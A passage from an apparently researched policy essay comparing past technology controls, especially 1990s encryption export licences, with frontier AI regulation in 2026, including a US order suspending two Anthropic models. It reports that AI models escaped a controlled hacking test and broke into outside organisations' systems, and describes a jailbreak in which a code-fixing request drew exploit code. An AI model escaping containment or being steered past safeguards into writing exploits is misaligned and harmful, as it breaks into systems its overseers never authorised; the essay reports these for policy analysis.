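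The machine, an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, won a public contest by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet. Rambus' *DES Key Search* gives the number of possible keys as 72,057,594,037,927,936, and the group was somewhat lucky to find the right one after trying only about a quarter of them. Dr. Dobb's put the average search at four and a half days.

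The group, a small charity, wanted to discredit the export rules, but nobody had to take its result on trust, because it published the machine's full design. It published only on paper, since putting the design online might have been a crime. Two months after the first search, the administration freed exports of 56-bit encryption, which the group had already shown it could break. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) reported that in January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers' computers found another key in under 23 hours.

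### The January 2000 rules

In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Before the full House could vote, the administration announced on 16 September that it would make similar changes itself. Officials therefore kept control of the rules and could change them again without asking Congress.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to foreign individuals and businesses after a one-time technical review. If the bureau did not object within 30 days, the company could start shipping. Companies could also sell widely sold "retail" products to foreign governments, but still needed a licence to sell them other products. The rules kept the bans on sales to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

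Programmers who published source code for anyone to use free of charge no longer needed a review and only had to email the Bureau of Export Administration a copy or the web address. Foreign employees of American computer companies could also work on encryption in the United States without an export licence, according to the bureau's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

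### Why the licence gave way

PGP showed in 1991 that people could copy strong encryption across borders, yet the export licence survived for almost nine more years. It survived because the government could still control companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad, even though it could not control every copy of a program. Those companies mattered because most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program, and in the 1990s a few American companies made most of those programs.

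The government's control over encryption exports weakened as demand grew. Online shopping made encryption important to ordinary customers, and American companies feared losing those customers to foreign competitors. By March 1996 one survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. That figure overstated the competition, because a government study the same year found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. But foreign competition was growing. Programmers around the world were writing open-source software, and foreigners could easily add strong encryption to an American program exported without it.

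Co-operation with other governments might have closed this gap. In December 1998 American negotiators persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which co-ordinates export controls, to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but each country could still decide how to apply the controls. The following year a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a surveillance network led by the United States and Britain. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their businesses, and became much less willing to limit encryption for Washington's benefit. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, and the United States soon loosened its own rules to match.

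Fixing the limit at 40 bits made matters worse, because computers became faster and a 40-bit key gave customers less protection every year. Raising the limit periodically, as the National Research Council suggested, would have helped, but officials would still have had to choose between a key too weak to protect customers and one too strong for the NSA. Laws that set a computing threshold for AI can also become outdated, though for different reasons.

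The courts probably affected the timing more than the outcome. The government faced a real risk that the Supreme Court would strike down its controls on source code, and changing the rules removed that risk. But the appeals court had objected mainly to the vague criteria and the lack of deadlines and judicial review, all of which officials could have fixed while keeping the licence. Those fixes would have done less to satisfy companies, which wanted to sell products with strong encryption. The military also had an interest in those sales. It wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could afford to build in strong encryption.

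### What the controls delayed, and what they left behind

Intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run, and the committee understood export controls as a way to delay this. It concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American products dominated the market and foreign companies had not filled the gap. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, say it worked for forty of its fifty years.

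It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the licence. Few people used encryption in the United States either, and many customers did not think about security. The controls were also least effective against the most important targets, since major powers designed their own ciphers. They probably worked best against people who would have used strong encryption if it had come with their software but would not have looked for it.

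Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, though most ordinary products now need little or no official attention.

The weak export editions also lasted longer than anyone intended. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method that both support. Programmers added export modes to this process in the 1990s, and many left them in place after 2000 so that old software would still work. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker who could intercept the connection could make the two computers use one of these modes, even if both supported much stronger encryption. The attacker could then break the short key and read or alter the traffic. Americans were as exposed as foreigners, and companies had to update browsers and servers around the world to remove modes that had served no legal purpose for 15 years.

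## Frontier AI in 2026: the binding limits that exist and the licences proposed

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending software against attackers.

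That Friday, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. The department had licensed encryption exports in the 1990s, but a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

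### Does using a model count as an export?

Officials did not need a new regulation, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

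According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That was an awkward legal basis for restricting all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. The department also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

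To cover people inside the United States, the department relied on the deemed-export rule, which it had also applied to encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies the rule to "technology" and source code but not object code. A company that shows a visiting engineer the plans of a controlled machine may need a licence, even if the plans never leave the building. Permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

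Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and get answers, but never see the model's parameters. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release, and treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that a model's users receive its technology. The House of Representatives seems to have noticed the same gap, because in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

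The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using this technique, called distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code.

Rozenshtein also suggests that a detailed answer about building a tool for cyberattacks might itself be an export, because export law counts information needed to develop or use a controlled item as technology. This argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify cutting off someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate such requests from dangerous ones.

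The export rules fit the parameters much better, since anyone who has them can run the model. But a limit on the parameters alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. People sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for citizenship, and they can easily disguise their location. The R Street Institute, a think tank, adds that the order did nothing to stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

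Business customers made the problem harder. Suppose a bank in New York has a programming tool that sends requests to Fable 5, and some of its programmers are in the country on work visas. Anthropic sees requests from the bank, but only the bank knows who typed them. Wilful violations of US export law are punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so blocking everyone was the safest way to comply. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

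The order took effect very quickly because both models ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's parameters, the same letter would have achieved very little, just as prosecutors could never retrieve the copies of PGP that spread abroad in 1991.

### A disputed danger

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, meaning a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

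David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that government officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only after it refused. He said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It then tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 gave little protection against this technique, because an attacker could use another model.

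Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the department's letter did not explain the danger, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials wanted to punish the company, but a published test would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

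More testing before the launch might not have prevented the dispute. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were likely, and the government acted on one three days after release. A licence granted on 9 June would have led to the same dispute unless its conditions specified which later discoveries justified a suspension.

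Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes scoring each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people could find the technique

Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first. The scores could help officials tell an embarrassing flaw from an emergency, but a regulator would have good reason to be wary of a scale that the developers wrote for themselves.

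### How access came back

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter, which also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from the licence requirement. The more dangerous version returned first, probably because officials could approve its users by name.

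The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks suspicious requests. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for testing them, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

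On the day Lutnick wrote his letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, as the White House had asked. But OpenAI said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

Lutnick had two of the four parts of a licence, an authority and a powerful sanction, but no published test. Anthropic could not look up what it had to do to get its models back, so it had to negotiate. The appeals court in the Bernstein case had objected to similarly open-ended discretion over encryption. The episode will also change how other developers see the government's voluntary testing, since they now know officials can shut down a model on a Friday evening.

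### What binds developers in December 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. In late July the White House was reportedly close to finishing its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but it was still unclear which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

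The European Union's AI Act is the strongest general law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents.

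The developer can still release the model without a licence or prior approval. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer. If the risk is serious enough, it can also order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, much like a regulator suspending a licence.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can fine a company for breaking its plan, which makes the company's voluntary promises binding.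 The company can change the plan, but it must publish the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

| Law | Permission before release? | Outside audit? | Disclosure? | Maximum fine |
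|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | The Commission can test a model itself | Yes, mostly to regulators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | No | No | Yes, to the public and the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | Yes, to the public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

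Developers may also have to pay after harm occurs. A victim in the United States can sue under a state's ordinary liability law, but must usually show that the developer was careless or its product defective. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, do not require a victim to prove carelessness. This could help someone who loses files because of a faulty AI program. Liability is much less useful against a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth.

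Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside audit could be more demanding than anything in the California law, but a company that dropped its auditor would risk only bad publicity and the President's displeasure, though the latter is a real risk after June.

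### Five designs for a licence

The main proposals differ over when a developer would need permission and who would grant it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested licences in 2023, and Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a scheme based on product approval. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft. In July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an industry-funded body, TechCentral reported. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, proposed tying the licence to the sale of shares.

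| Proposal | Trigger | Test | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Releasing, and perhaps training, a model that could be dangerous | Compliance with safety standards, including risk assessment and outside scrutiny | A government regulator | Fines or loss of the licence |
| Salvador | Starting one of the largest training runs, then releasing the model | Experiments that demonstrate safety | A government regulator | Refusal of permission to train or release |
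| Amodei | Releasing a frontier model | A third party's assessment of whether the risks are unacceptable | A federal agency | A blocked release |
| Hassabis | Releasing a frontier model in the United States | Tests for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | An industry-funded body under government oversight | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |
| Common Dreams | Selling shares to the public | Independent evaluation, plus insurance | A federal licensing authority | No share sale, and orders to pause |

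Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one option, suitable only for the most dangerous AI work. They suggested that a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could be a first filter, because a developer can estimate the number of calculations before training begins. A licence to release a model is easier to justify than a licence to train one, since most people are exposed to the risks only after release. But thieves can steal an unreleased model, and its developer can use it carelessly.

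In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a controlled test of their hacking abilities and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Mondaq (2026). A licence required only for release would not have covered any of these tests.

Salvador's scheme would cover them better because a company planning one of the largest training runs would need approval before starting and again before releasing the model. The regulator would keep monitoring the model after release. Salvador admits that the scheme has serious difficulties. A company might release a model without permission, and officials would have to define what counts as ready, run reliable experiments, and have a quick way to approve safe models.

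Amodei's proposed agency would focus on the release of models. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He wrote this days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Anthropic's objection to that letter was consistent with its support for regulation, because it accepted that the government should be able to block a model but wanted Congress to set the procedure first.

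Hassabis modelled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body supervised by a federal agency, which American brokers pay for and must obey. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory for any frontier model in the US market, including foreign and open-weight ones. Start-ups and university projects would be exempt. Independent experts would make up a majority of the board.

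The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Their support is useful because the companies have staff and equipment that a new government agency would struggle to assemble. It is also a reason for caution, since companies rarely endorse a regulator they expect to refuse them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, called a standard with voluntary compliance "a suggestion" and argued that comparable international bodies worked because ignoring them had real consequences.

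The plan has other gaps. Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that fails a test after publication. The Commerce Department would also keep its export powers, so it could send another letter to a developer that had passed every test, unless Congress limited those powers when it created the new body.

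The Common Dreams proposal would instead have Congress forbid frontier developers from selling shares to the public until they have a federal licence. Anthropic was preparing to raise more than $100 billion through such a sale. The same conditions would apply to the AI work of companies that have already sold shares, such as Alphabet and Meta. A licence would require independent evaluation and enough insurance or compensation funds to cover plausible harms. Regulators could order a pause in training or release, and directors could be personally liable.

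Share sales are an attractive trigger because they are easy to define and hard to hide. The article also argues that shareholders would resist later limits, particularly once pension funds owned the shares. But a company with enough revenue or private investment could avoid the stock market and might then build the same models with less public scrutiny, so Congress would need a separate trigger for private developers.

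None of the five proposals has become law. Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Critics also doubt that one licensing body could judge a technology with so many uses.

### Britain's missing powers

Britain has no frontier AI statute either, and most of the models it uses come from abroad. AISI can test them only when developers co-operate. The US order made this dependence obvious. *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's summary of its report on science diplomacy, warns that allies could cut off Britain's access "at whim".

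Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Labour Party's autumn conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a large frontier model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer, who thought the minister was overstating the position. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other material, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law also does little to control a model that a company trains in California and sells in London.

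In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban superintelligence outright. The bill defines the banned systems partly by their "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". An inspector could not check this as easily as the age of an embryo, and by the time a system demonstrated the capability it might be too late. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", the resources needed to build such a system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in the United States, together with a moratorium on AI development until safety rules exist.

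Sobel's bill, like Enoch Powell's on embryos, is a private member's bill and has little chance of passing without government support. Members of the House of Lords tried a narrower approach with amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services. The amendments would have let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre as a last resort. The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office said Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the technology.

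In mid-October the government proposed its own new clause for the same bill. It would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require the companies to run tests, and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. The clause would give Britain a legal right to examine models that AISI now sees only by invitation.

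Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament very little time to examine it. She also feared that more regulation would delay access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The figures make delay a realistic concern, but they do not show how much of it regulation caused or whether a delayed model was safe. Smith's point about bargaining power is harder to answer, because a penalty that drives a developer out of the British market also deprives British hospitals and companies of its model.

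The Commons business committee opened an inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by representatives of four leading developers. It published its conclusions on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection:

- no definition of unacceptable harms or levels of risk
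- no statutory power to gain access to models
- no independent check on developers' safety claims
- weak controls on training, testing, containment and developers' internal use of models
- no compulsory safety assessment before the release of a high-risk system
- no duty to report incidents and near misses
- no power to stop unsafe development or release
- weak safeguards for models that a developer cannot recall
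- inadequate liability and routes to compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But the MPs found that each company set its own safety threshold and decided for itself whether it had met that threshold. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the proposed regulator could require independent checks, pause risky training and tests, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service that its developer could not control.

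Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. British embryo law similarly separates political choices from technical ones. Because AISI's researchers would not be involved in enforcement, developers might be more willing to keep co-operating with them.

The committee's proposals come close to a licence. Their effect would depend largely on whether a developer had to wait for the regulator's approval or could release a model unless the regulator objected. If developers could release by default, the regulator would need to find any danger quickly and might have to defend its objection against a wealthy company. Requiring approval would give developers a reason to produce convincing evidence early, but a slow or understaffed regulator could hold up useful models.

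## What made the limits binding: the cases compared

In 1962 the US government could stop a private satellite by declining to sell a launch. The launch was a control point, meaning a resource, place or step that everyone must use or pass through and that an authority can close. Thirty years later, by contrast, federal prosecutors could not retrieve any copies of PGP. The table compares the control points in the cases so far.

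| Regime | Limit | Control point | Who judged compliance | Sanction | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat | One satellite company, on terms set by Congress | Rockets that only governments had | FCC | No launch, or a court order | Companies built their own rockets |
| Article VI | No private space activity without a state's authorisation and supervision | Each state's power over its territory and nationals | Each government | Protests from other states and claims for damage | No inspectorate, and many states without space laws |
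| US launch licence | Caps on public risk, plus insurance | The launch | FAA | Grounding, fines or loss of the licence | Small fines and proposed waivers |
| HFEA licence | No embryo kept beyond 14 days, and no treatment or research without a licence | Laboratories and clinics in Britain | HFEA | Prison, suspension or loss of the licence | Techniques that the Act did not foresee |
| NSFNET policy | Mainly research and education traffic | The subsidised backbone | NSF, if anyone | Loss of access | Private networks |
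| ICANN contracts | Rules on disputed names and, since 2024, on phishing and similar abuse | The shared root zone | ICANN and dispute panels | Loss of a name or of accreditation | Still in force, but many national endings are outside them |
| Encryption licence | Short keys for most exports | American companies' foreign sales | State Department, then Commerce | Refusal of a licence, or prosecution | Copying, foreign products and customers' demand |
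| Frontier AI in 2026 | US ban on foreign access to two models; EU safety duties | The developer's computers; the EU market | Commerce Department; European Commission | Prison; fines or withdrawal from the market | The US lifted its ban after 18 days, and nobody can recall published parameters |

Comsat's special terms, the NSFNET policy and the encryption licence stopped being binding when people found ways around them that officials did not control. Private money paid for new rockets and networks, while people got encryption by copying it or from foreign programmers. The government was willing to lose the first two controls because it wanted private business to take over. ICANN's rules outlasted American supervision because a registrar that left the system could no longer sell .com names.

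IVF fits this pattern less well. No government had a monopoly on the equipment, and a British scientist could move to an American laboratory with private money. The limit held because it applied to everyone in Britain regardless of who paid, and because scientists work with colleagues and want to publish. But the limit was also easy to obey until 2016, when laboratories first came close to reaching it.

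A control point can work without catching everybody. The encryption licence lasted almost nine years after PGP spread abroad, because most people used whatever a few American companies sold them. But the authority must be willing to use its power. SpaceX launched SN8 after the FAA refused a waiver, and was flying again within two months. Eight well-known regimes, most of them American, are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest what to look for in AI.

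### Harding's argument and Chesterman's objections

Verity Harding draws a more hopeful lesson from the histories of space, IVF and the internet. In *AI Needs You*, she argues that democratic societies have shaped powerful technologies before and can do so again. She was Google DeepMind's global head of policy and now runs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge.

Harding credits American presidents with balancing defence against international co-operation, which led to the Outer Space Treaty. She thinks Britain handled IVF well by setting careful boundaries and seeking consensus. She attributes ICANN's success to "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms". According to Princeton University Press' summary of her book, *AI Needs You*, she concludes from this history that AI should be peaceful in intent, accept limitations, serve purpose rather than profit, and rest on public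 trust.

Harding rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. In the BCG Henderson Institute interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she says that talking about an arms race helps to create one, and then "anything goes in pursuit of winning". According to TIME, she hopes for international agreement on AI despite the tension between the United States and China. The space treaty lends some support to that hope, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it during the Cold War.

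Chesterman agrees that the public should have more say over AI but calls Harding's choice of examples "curious". He points out that private interests now drive space exploration, and that Elon Musk, who dominates the American programme, is also a leading figure in AI. He adds that IVF had an unusually clear goal, which made it easier to debate and to set limits on. He considers ICANN's remit an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes".

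His point about space is partly right. One company is now powerful enough to defy a regulator with few consequences. But the treaty's negotiators expected private companies in space, and those companies still need a government's permission to launch. A different weakness of Harding's example is that diplomats made the treaty with little public involvement. It shows that rival governments can agree on rules, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary citizens can influence a technology.

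On IVF, Chesterman is right about treatment but underestimates the argument over research. Most people could understand why a couple wanted a baby. But creating embryos for experiments split the Warnock Committee, and MPs at first voted heavily for Powell's ban, so the 14-day limit was not an obvious outcome at the time.

A clear purpose did help the HFEA, though, because it could reject research that served none of the purposes in the 1990 Act. A company that trains a general-purpose model could not give a regulator a complete list of the model's purposes. IVF is also Harding's best evidence for public participation, since the Warnock Committee received hundreds of submissions and Parliament then debated the subject for six years.

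The cases support Chesterman most strongly on ICANN, which has kept companies' co-operation by staying out of arguments over what people publish. Chesterman adds that the internet's openness helped companies build tools for surveillance and for making money from people's attention. ICANN's contracts did nothing to prevent that. These contracts are a good model for making a narrow duty binding across borders, but not for deciding which AI systems are too dangerous.

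Chesterman also points out that Harding's book appeals to ordinary citizens but gives much of the credit to a few leaders, including three presidents, Mary Warnock, Margaret Thatcher and Al Gore. Institutions explain at least as much in these cases. The compromise in Article VI came from a committee in which neither superpower could outvote the other, and NSF's lawyers based the agency's use policy on its founding statute.

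He suggests weapons of mass destruction as a better example of control, because states have largely kept them for themselves. That comparison is also flawed, because private companies already own the leading AI models.

### Chips and data centres

Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips, usually in big data centres. Chips are a promising control point because nobody can copy one by downloading a file. *New rules?*, a 2024 study by Davies and Smakman for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that a few American companies control most of the computing infrastructure that AI development needs.

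The US government already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the chips can still get there through other countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to tighten the controls. Better enforcement would help, since a warehouse full of chips is much easier to find than a copied program.

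Developers can also do more with fewer chips. On a common index, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about six months later, at 148. Epoch estimates that training Kimi took less than a tenth as many calculations as training GPT-5 and stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the comparison suggests that a chip shortage may delay a developer without stopping it.

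### Developers, cloud companies and markets

Frontier AI companies are few and easy to identify. In June 2026, one letter to Anthropic cut off access to two models worldwide within hours. No agency could have stopped thousands of small programmers that way.

Several proposals rely on this concentration. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft builds on a framework covering only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

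Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. This would prevent another unexplained order like the one in June. It would also give a company with good lawyers many chances to resist, and officials might struggle to prove a danger before it had hurt anyone.

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal wants much broader control. Her framework would require Congress to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new authority would issue charters to smaller ones. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure behind them, but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

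Separating models from infrastructure could make cloud companies more useful as gatekeepers. Amazon rents computers to AI developers, sells access to other companies' models and develops its own. If a law required it to cut off unlicensed developers, it would be policing its own competitors. An independent cloud company would have less reason to treat developers unfairly, though it would still not want to lose a large customer.

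States might also enforce limits by controlling access to customers. Davies and Smakman found that British medicines regulators get most of their leverage from the rule that nobody may sell a medicine without authorisation. They also found that smaller countries tend to follow the decisions of American and European regulators, whose markets are much larger. The EU could therefore probably make a foreign AI company accept conditions that Britain could not impose alone. But a developer that gives its model away has less to lose from being shut out of a market, and a ban on unlicensed sales would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

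### Open-weight models and developers abroad

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, a regulator can no longer control the model by controlling the developer. The regulator would still have some influence over the largest models, because running them takes expensive equipment. Running Kimi K3 on local computers is unrealistic, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of work by the research firm RedMonk. Most users would have to rent computing power, and a government could order cloud companies not to host a dangerous model. But users could rent from a cloud company abroad, and smaller models need much less equipment.

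The best open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and late May 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind their private work could be longer.

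For hacking, the lag seems somewhat longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI put the previous version 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. All these figures depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show.

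If the United States refused to let a company release a dangerous model, an open-weight model with similar abilities might therefore appear within a year, and perhaps much sooner. The refusal could still be worthwhile if it gave software companies time to fix the flaws the model could exploit. It might even lengthen the lag, because a foreign laboratory needs access to a model to copy it by distillation.

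How much the lag matters depends on the harm. The encryption licence could still serve its purpose after thousands of copies had leaked, since intelligence agencies benefited as long as most people used weak encryption. A licence meant to stop a biological attack could fail if one copy reached an attacker. But if the worry is that a company will lose control of its most advanced model during testing, supervising the few leading developers would cover much of the danger.

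Foreign supply is a more serious problem for AI than it was for encryption in the early 1990s, when American products dominated the market. RedMonk found that the largest and best open-weight models were almost all Chinese. In the first week of July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 63% of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Their share was 4.5% in early 2025. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but many businesses would evidently notice losing these models.

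Later that month, the White House discovered how unpopular a ban might be. It accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and hinted that it might forbid American companies to use Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. The signatories had a commercial interest in cheap models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

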